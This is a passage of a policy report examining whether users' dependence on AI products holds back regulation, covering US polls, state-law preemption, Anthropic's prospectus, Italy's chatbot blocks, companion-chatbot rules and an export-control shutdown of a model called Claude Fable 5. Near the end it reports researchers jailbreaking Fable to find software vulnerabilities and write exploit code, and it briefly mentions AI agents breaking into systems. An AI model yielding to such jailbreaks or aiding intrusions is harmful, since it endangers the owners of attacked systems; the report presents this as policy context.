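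The rules in the ridesharing study protected the passengers themselves. The closest equivalents for AI are protections for a chatbot's own users, such as safeguards for people in crisis, but some GPT-4o users campaigned against even the rerouting of sensitive conversations. The worst risks from frontier models, such as cyberattacks, would fall largely on people who had never used the model involved. Barry and Pollman warn that popular support is a poor guide when a law protects outsiders, and give the example of a town that relaxes its pollution rules while cities downstream suffer the effects. An AI company's users would have little personal reason to demand protection for outsiders, so a campaign that mobilized them might not backfire as Uber's seems to have done.

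## Is public dependence what holds back AI rules?

In the United States, public dependence does not seem to be the main obstacle to AI rules. Most heavy AI users think the government has regulated AI too little, and officials who oppose new rules mostly cite innovation and competition with China. Businesses and investors have a more obvious reason than the public to resist rules that slow down releases. But none of the main federal proposals would have taken ChatGPT away from adults, so it is still unclear whether public dependence would block a rule that did.

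### Do heavy users want fewer rules?

If dependence on AI turns people against regulation, heavy users should want less regulation than everyone else. The best poll on this is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the center asked 1,320 US adults how often they had used AI in the past month and whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate it.

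| Use of AI in the past month | People asked | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 253 | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 583 | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 483 | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users were more satisfied with the current amount of regulation, but they were the least likely to say there was too much. The share saying "too little" differed by eight points between heavy users and non-users, with a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the gap could be due to chance. The center found a similar pattern in February and March, though it surveyed mostly the same people. Party mattered far more than use, with 80 percent of Democrats saying "too little" compared with 58 percent of Republicans.

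Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from an October poll, in which 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, as did 62 percent of frequent users and 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and its summary gives neither the sample size nor the exact question, so this poll is weaker evidence than Annenberg's.

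A third poll points the other way. Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults online from 27 to 30 May 2026 whether they would trust the judgement of an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress more on AI regulation. Overall, they preferred their member of Congress by 34 percent to 26, with 40 percent unsure. But the 18 percent who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive by 44 percent to 34, according to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

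That group contained only about 270 people, so its ten-point lead is about as large as the margin of error. The Washington AI Network, which commissioned the poll with Morning Consult, released it on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Still, the result suggests a way that heavy users could become a political force. They could want more regulation in general but believe a chief executive who says a particular bill would ruin the product.

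All three polls measure use rather than dependence, and people can tell a pollster they want more regulation without giving anything up. None of the polls included a question for heavy users about a rule that would remove a feature they relied on. When OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, some of that model's users objected to a protection that many of them might have supported in the abstract.

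### The fight over state laws

The longest American dispute over AI rules is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt to add preemption to an unrelated bill also failed. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

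In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state laws that the administration considered too burdensome. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, justified this by saying that 50 different sets of state rules threatened to "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

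The framework does mention users once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), it said that states should not "unduly burden Americans' use of AI" for activities that would be legal without it. This is the closest the framework comes to the reasoning behind the political claim, but it is an argument about freedom that applies equally to people who have never used a chatbot. The administration didn't argue that people had come to rely on AI and would suffer without it.

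A bipartisan draft bill from June is harder to explain by legislators' fear of angry users. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while still letting them regulate how people use it. Legislators worried mainly about users would have done the reverse, because users are more likely to notice a restriction on what they can do with a chatbot than a rule about how a company trains it.

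Although the draft would have freed developers from some regulation, it would also have required the largest to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts to override state laws over the past year had come from the executive branch, and none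 was a statute.

### Did anyone mobilize the users?

An AI company could turn its users' dependence into political pressure by showing them a message asking them to write to their representatives, as Uber and TikTok did. Broadband Breakfast's articles on the preemption fight mostly describe pressure from the White House, trade associations and privacy groups, but they are short and focus on legislation, so they might not mention a campaign aimed at users.

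In December, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made an argument a little like Uber's. He said conflicting state requirements could lead some services to withdraw from states where complying was too difficult, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Legislators could take this as a warning that their constituents might lose a product. But Schruers was talking about compliance costs, especially for small businesses, and he was speaking on a conference panel, not in a message to millions of customers.

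Public dependence also can't easily explain why states pass AI laws while Congress doesn't, since people use chatbots in every state. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. California, Colorado, Texas and Utah have set rules for private companies. The Texas law bans developing AI that encourages suicide or self-harm. Such laws let companies keep selling their products, as the safety rules for Uber did.

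Colorado did weaken its broad 2024 AI act. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based largely on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The best-documented pressure on Colorado was legal. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both challenged the act in court, and the state rewrote it before any judge ruled.

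### From proposed clearance to a voluntary accord

The Trump administration came closest to strict federal control with a model the public couldn't use. In early May 2026, when Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, officials were considering whether to require government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

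This fits the political claim up to a point, because Mythos had no public following to defend it. But a simpler explanation is that its hacking ability alarmed officials. The lack of a following also did not lead to a binding rule that summer. In late September, Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) still described the market as unregulated.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

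Trump's public reasons for avoiding stronger measures were about growth and China. He vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He had already dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. He may have had unstated reasons too, such as concern about voters who like their chatbots, but that is a guess.

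### China, growth and campaign money

A government that fears losing a technological race with China has a reason to avoid slowing its own AI companies, even if no consumer uses AI. That fear could therefore explain resistance to AI rules on its own.

Politicians who make this argument do not seem to be following public opinion. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent and strict rules for 33 percent, while 23 percent were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation as the bigger risk, at 48 percent compared with 42 percent.

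The argument about growth is no more persuasive to the public. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59 percent of respondents wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Officials may still find the argument persuasive, because a slowdown would affect tax revenue and the stock market.

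CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It mainly concerns people and businesses that haven't adopted AI yet, so it gives officials a reason to avoid rules regardless of how much existing users depend on AI.

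The AI industry also spends heavily on politics, funding both sides of the argument over regulation, though not equally. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

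These donations are public, but their effect on any vote is harder to establish. The industry has also lost important fights, including the 99–1 vote in the Senate. In 2026, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill that CCIA had asked him to veto. Lobbyists may do better in Congress because they usually need only to stop a bill, which can fail in committee, in either chamber or on the president's desk.

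### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned public share sale, published on 26 October 2026, shows in unusual detail who depends on a frontier developer and what the developer depends on. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, each accounted for at least $100,000 of Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A regulator who restricted Claude would affect companies that, unlike individual users, employ their own lobbyists.

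How much those companies would lose is less clear. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, so the company may depend on some of its customers more than they depend on it.

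Anthropic depends on releasing new models. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If those models had been delayed by six months, Anthropic would have kept part of that revenue, because many customers would have gone on paying for the older model, but some would have left for a competitor. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a six-month delay could leave Anthropic charging for something that customers could get more cheaply elsewhere.

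The same figure is evidence against the claim that dependence on a particular model makes that model hard to restrict. If most customers move to a new model within six months, few can be very dependent on an old one. A government could probably restrict a single model without much resistance from businesses, provided they could keep using another. A rule that delayed every new model would meet much more resistance, first from the developers.

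Anthropic has also signed contracts worth up to $807 billion for computing power and other infrastructure, according to a New York Times tally reported by Muppidi and Hirsch. It can cancel some of them, but it must pay for the rest whether or not it needs the capacity. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computers and resell its models, so a rule that reduced its sales could hurt them in all three roles.

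Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did.

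A prospectus is a good source on a company's finances but a poor one on its political aims. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's commitments give it a strong reason to oppose rules that delay releases, but they don't show that it has done so. They also suggest how early release could make AI harder to regulate even if consumers never became attached to it. Selling access brings in revenue, which attracts investment and supports long contracts, and many other companies would then lose money if the releases stopped.

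### More users and more demand for rules

The strongest evidence against the political claim is that Americans have asked for more regulation while using AI more. Navigator's 66 percent in October 2026 was six points higher than in December 2025. Over the same period, the share who put AI among the five issues for the president and Congress to focus on tripled from 7 to 21 percent. In another poll published that October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

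Negative views of AI did not spread nearly as fast. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent a year earlier, a difference within the margin of error. People seem to have become more likely to treat AI as a political problem without becoming much more worried about it.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) had predicted something like this. It argued that as a new technology spreads, its harms accumulate, the public demands action and politicians respond.

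Wide use may not have caused the new demand, though. In 2026, AI agents also broke into other companies' systems, AI executives issued public warnings, and a dispute over data centres grew. Annenberg's two polls suggest that the data centre dispute mattered a good deal. Between the winter and the summer, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who thought the government had regulated AI too little rose only from 65 to 68 percent, which could be chance. Heavy users opposed local data centres almost as often as non-users did (60 percent compared with 64 percent).

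In an NBC exit poll from the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The question combined the two subjects, so the results don't show how many voters wanted rules for frontier models and how many wanted lower electricity bills.

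Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and several incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. The new Congress will be a better test of whether public dependence holds back regulation, because more of its members say they want rules. Trump could still veto a bill, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A veto of a popular bill would be little evidence that public dependence was the obstacle.

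### Why do developers ask for rules?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that frontier models needed regulation and independent tests before release. Their statements count against the view that companies release models early to escape regulation. Critics see such calls as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

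Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft used the same threshold for its strictest duties. Amodei's reply is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one to the charge that Anthropic wants rules that suit large companies, because a firm can gain from regulation that burdens rivals of its own size or reassures customers and investors.

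Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, made that second charge when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause delayed OpenAI's own work, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

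OpenAI's position has changed more often. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but, according to Brookings, told it in May 2025 that no regulation was needed. A cynical explanation is that OpenAI asks for rules when it expects to shape them. Altman could also have sincerely changed his mind because OpenAI's models were far more dangerous in 2026 than a year earlier.

The public tends to be cynical about industry-backed AI rules. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight, 43 percent said such rules were mainly designed to benefit companies, and 9 percent said they were mainly meant to reduce harm, according to Qazinform's *Americans support stronger AI oversight, new survey finds*. The survey measures distrust, and respondents had no special knowledge of what the companies intended.

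Looking at which rules the companies request is more useful. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests some frontier models by agreement with their developers. He told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that office, and were instead promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own auditors. Stosz now works for an organisation that does such evaluations, so he has an interest too. But his complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even a developer that sincerely wanted regulation would be choosing its own auditor.

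## How do regulators treat AI products already in wide use?

Regulators seldom keep a popular AI product away from adults for long. Italy blocked two chatbots in 2023, and a US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but officials let all three return once their makers had made or promised changes. More often, officials leave a product on sale and attach conditions, such as age checks or warnings. In most of these cases, factors such as a fault the company could fix or technical standards that weren't ready explain the leniency better than users' dependence on the product does.

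The table compares the main interventions. Rules that covered many products at once have no single launch date to count from.

| Product and place | Time from launch to action | Power used | What changed | Service and user reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | More than 5 years | Emergency order under data protection law | Age gate, new privacy policy, a way to report bad replies | Off in Italy for over five months |
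| ChatGPT, Italy | 4 months | Emergency order under data protection law | Privacy notices, age gate, a right to object to use of data | Off in Italy for about four weeks; some users found ways round the block |
| Companion chatbots, US | Varied | Federal order to supply information | Nothing directly | Continued |
| Companion chatbots, California | Varied | New state law | Disclosure, suicide protocols, break reminders for minors | Continued |
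| Character.AI, worldwide | About 3 years | None; the company acted under pressure | Under-18s lost open-ended chat | Continued for adults; some teenagers posted farewells |
| Human-like agents, China | Varied | New national rules | ByteDance and Alibaba disabled some custom agents | Their main chatbots continued |
| General-purpose models, EU | Varied | AI Act | New duties, with two extra years for older models | Continued |
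| Claude Fable 5, US order | 3 days | Export controls | New filter, closer work with government testers | Off worldwide for about 18 days; one company sued the government |

### Italy's two blocks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data. While investigating a company, a national authority can order it to stop using the data. Such an order effectively blocks a chatbot, because it can't answer people without processing what they type.

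Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against the companion app Replika on 2 February 2023, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Replika had been on the market since 2017, according to Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). The app did not check users' ages, although its maker, Luka, said it was only for adults.

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority's later decision on the case, records that Luka blocked Italian users and asked the Garante on 31 March, and again in April, to lift the order. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend it on six conditions. Luka had to show users a new privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, stop rejected children from trying again with another date of birth, and make it easy for people to see or delete their data. It also had to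 submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies. In mid-July Luka told the Garante that it had done all this and would apply the measures when the service reopened.

Luka also grandfathered some Replika users. It had removed erotic conversation from the product in February 2023, which distressed many users. By the end of March it had restored the feature for people who were already active on 1 February, but not for new users. For Italy it offered a stricter arrangement, with a free version and a paid one that allowed romantic but not sexual content. Attached users had won an exemption from the company, but Luka still offered the regulator a version without the feature.

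The Garante blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach and four months after the launch. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate and worried about its effect on business and innovation. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing online blocks rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Programmers were probably among ChatGPT's heaviest early users, so these results suggest that people did not yet depend on it heavily.

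In *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April 2023, Garante privacy gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet the main conditions for bringing ChatGPT back. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, ask users to confirm their age, and let people correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In a statement quoted by ANSA (2023), the Garante said OpenAI had given people in Europe more information and simpler ways to exercise their rights. The broadcaster DW reported that users had gained some rights to opt out.

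OpenAI did not have to meet some of the conditions until after ChatGPT was back. It had until 15 May to run a public information campaign and until 30 September to introduce age verification that went beyond asking people their age.

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for 29 days, while Replika, which had far fewer users, was unavailable for more than five months. This difference is consistent with officials going easier on popular products, but it could also reflect how Replika's developer, Luka, responded and what it had to fix. Luka waited eight weeks before first asking the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to lift the order, and a companion app that offered sexual conversation and had no age checks was harder to fix than a privacy notice.

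### How OpenAI escaped the fine

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not tell people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also concluded that OpenAI had not run the information campaign ordered in April 2023. If so, OpenAI left one of the conditions for ChatGPT's return unmet for well over a year while Italians kept using the chatbot. OpenAI disputed these findings.

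On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine on appeal because the Garante had no authority to impose it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). No court has decided who was right in the underlying dispute. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for its activities across the EU. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block. The Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened penalty proceedings. The court ruled that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland.

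The Garante had argued that Ireland was responsible only for continuing breaches, and that Italy could still punish those that had already ended. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland. The firm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, which the court did not decide.

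OpenAI won because of where its subsidiary was. Its popularity in Italy had no bearing on the legal question, but the length of the investigation helped it. A company can reorganise during a slow investigation, and this one lasted long enough for OpenAI to come under a different regulator.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes European enforcement against generative AI as "one fine, zero survivors". That count seems to leave out Replika, perhaps because the case was still under appeal. Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release of May 2025, announced a €5 million fine against Luka, Replika's developer, and a new investigation into how the company trained its model. The Garante also said that Replika's age checks were still deficient in several respects, more than two years after it blocked the chatbot.

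The Garante appears to use blocks for emergencies and fines for breaches it has finished investigating. It blocked ChatGPT in 2023 on suspicion, but in 2024, when it believed it had proved several breaches, it imposed a fine and let the service continue. Fear of blocking a product that had become much more popular could explain the change for ChatGPT, but the Garante treated Replika the same way, even though Replika was much smaller and its age checks were still poor.

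Italy's data protection authority was still willing to block a popular chatbot. In January 2025 it ordered a block on China's DeepSeek within days of the app's sudden worldwide success, after the companies behind it claimed that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI and Luka had cooperated with the authority, which may have mattered more for their chatbots' return than how many users they had.

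### Companion chatbots in the United States

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders imposed no restrictions, but the companies' answers could lead to enforcement. The FTC issued the orders 16 days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, and almost three years after Character.AI opened to the public.

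California went further a month later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. The law, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, companies must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

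An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. Legislators removed that restriction, which was the one aimed most directly at what keeps users coming back, and kept the rules that companies could satisfy by adding warnings and procedures.

On the day he signed that law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom wrote that the bill's broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors, and that minors needed to learn to use AI safely.

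Newsom's veto is some of the better evidence that officials hesitate to take AI products away, because he openly gave users' loss of access as his reason. But he was referring to skills teenagers would need in the future, and did not claim that they already depended on chatbots. He also had an unstated reason to veto the bill, since technology trade groups had opposed it.

Character.AI then made roughly the change that the vetoed bill might have forced. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited their chat time, starting at two hours a day. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons, and it was also facing lawsuits from families. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide.

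The removal was permanent and affected some of the users most likely to be attached. Some of them publicly mourned their characters, much as adults had mourned GPT-4o, but Character.AI did not restore the feature as OpenAI had restored GPT-4o. Character.AI had less to lose, since minors made up less than a tenth of its users, according to its chief executive. Teenagers also can't vote, and their parents were among those demanding the change.

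### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind people after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to an AI, to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide, and to get a guardian's consent before giving children emotional companionship. It would also have required extra safety assessments for services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so widely used products would have faced more scrutiny.

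ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable human-like custom agents as the date for new rules approached, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). As in Italy, the companies' response differed from the official measure, since the rules regulate human-like services but the two companies chose to withdraw some of theirs. For a company whose main business is a general-purpose chatbot, giving up a side feature may have been cheaper than meeting the new duties.

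China left chatbots available and attached conditions, even though its leaders don't face competitive elections. They have other reasons to avoid annoying hundreds of millions of people, and they want a strong AI industry. Still, regulators in very different political systems chose conditions over bans, which suggests that conditions have advantages besides avoiding voters' anger. The main one is that most uses of a chatbot are harmless, and a rule can target the rest.

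### Europe's longer deadlines

The EU's AI Act gives general-purpose models that were already on the market extra time to comply. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Models released there before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

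As with e-cigarettes, release before the cut-off date matters more than popularity. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, got the extra two years, as did obscure models released in July 2025. GPT-5 went straight to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users but did not qualify, because it came out on 7 August 2025, five days too late.

The rule also does less for frontier models than it seems to, because developers replace them quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT almost 18 months before the model's deadline. Most exempt models will be out of general use before the exemption ends, unless developers successfully argue that a new version built on an old base model still counts as the old model.

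Legislators often give existing products time to adapt. They had a practical reason to do so here, because a developer may not have kept the records needed to describe training data it collected years earlier, a problem that would exist even if nobody used the model.

In 2026 the EU also delayed its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that help employers choose whom to hire. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of those rules would have applied. It moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

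Employers and software companies had more reason to want this delay than job applicants, who don't choose the software that ranks them and would hardly protest if it disappeared. Consumer dependence is therefore a poor explanation for the delay. The same law added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. So legislators could move quickly against a use of AI that had caused a public scandal while postponing other duties.

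### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to it. The order also covered Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter on the evening of 12 June that both models were now under export controls. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order.

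Anthropic had little choice. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic had also resisted withdrawing Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to do so.

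A report from Amazon researchers worried officials. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

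If Anthropic is right, the government restricted a three-day-old product while leaving alone older, more widely used ones that could do the same thing. That would be the unequal treatment the political claim predicts. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, and officials had a sensible reason to treat Fable differently. Its underlying model was much better at hacking than the others, so a flaw in its safeguards might have exposed abilities the older models didn't have.

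The legal basis was weak. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. *Export* was also an odd word for what Anthropic was doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign developer might train a copy on enough of those answers, but under its own rules, potential access alone had not counted as a release.

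Early public release may also provide a legal defence. The export rules exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, and the essay calls this a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid them. The exemption doesn't clearly apply, because nobody outside Anthropic had received the model itself. But if the government insists that access is a form of release, it can less easily deny that giving the whole public access is a form of publication. If a court accepted this argument, a public model would be harder to control than a restricted one, even if few people depended on it.

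A company called Legion Legaltech went to court over the controls on 23 June, but the government lifted them a week later. Anthropic didn't go to court. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, afterwards told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again to users worldwide the next day.

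By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models with important new abilities in national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

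Anthropic presented these promises as commitments and proposals, so the government may not be able to enforce them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable and to strengthen American leadership in AI. He did not mention users who had lost access. Those users still had Anthropic's older models, and few can have come to depend on Fable in three days.

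### Should governments ban chatbots?

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a ban on chatbots would do more harm than good, partly because legislators can't define well what to ban. An exception for educational tools might cover a purpose-built tutoring program but not a general chatbot that a pupil uses to study the same subject. A ban would also require officials to decide which kinds of expression are useful enough to allow, which raises free speech problems under the US Constitution.

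She also stresses what users would lose. People with autism use ChatGPT to prepare for difficult conversations, and blind people use it to describe their surroundings. For people who can't afford or can't face a therapist, a chatbot may be the only help available at night. She cites 30 Replika users who said the app stopped them from attempting suicide.

Those 30 came from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024. They were describing their own experience, and we can't know what they would have done without the app. The survey also could not include anyone who had died. But the same caution applies to the lawsuits on the other side, and a regulator who considered only the deaths would ignore people a ban might hurt.

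The case for bans is strongest for children, who are less able than adults to judge a relationship with a machine. Common Sense Media concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Gentler measures also depend on companies carrying them out well. Replika's age checks were still poor two years after Italy blocked it, and OpenAI's safeguards could weaken in the long conversations that a lonely teenager is likely to have.

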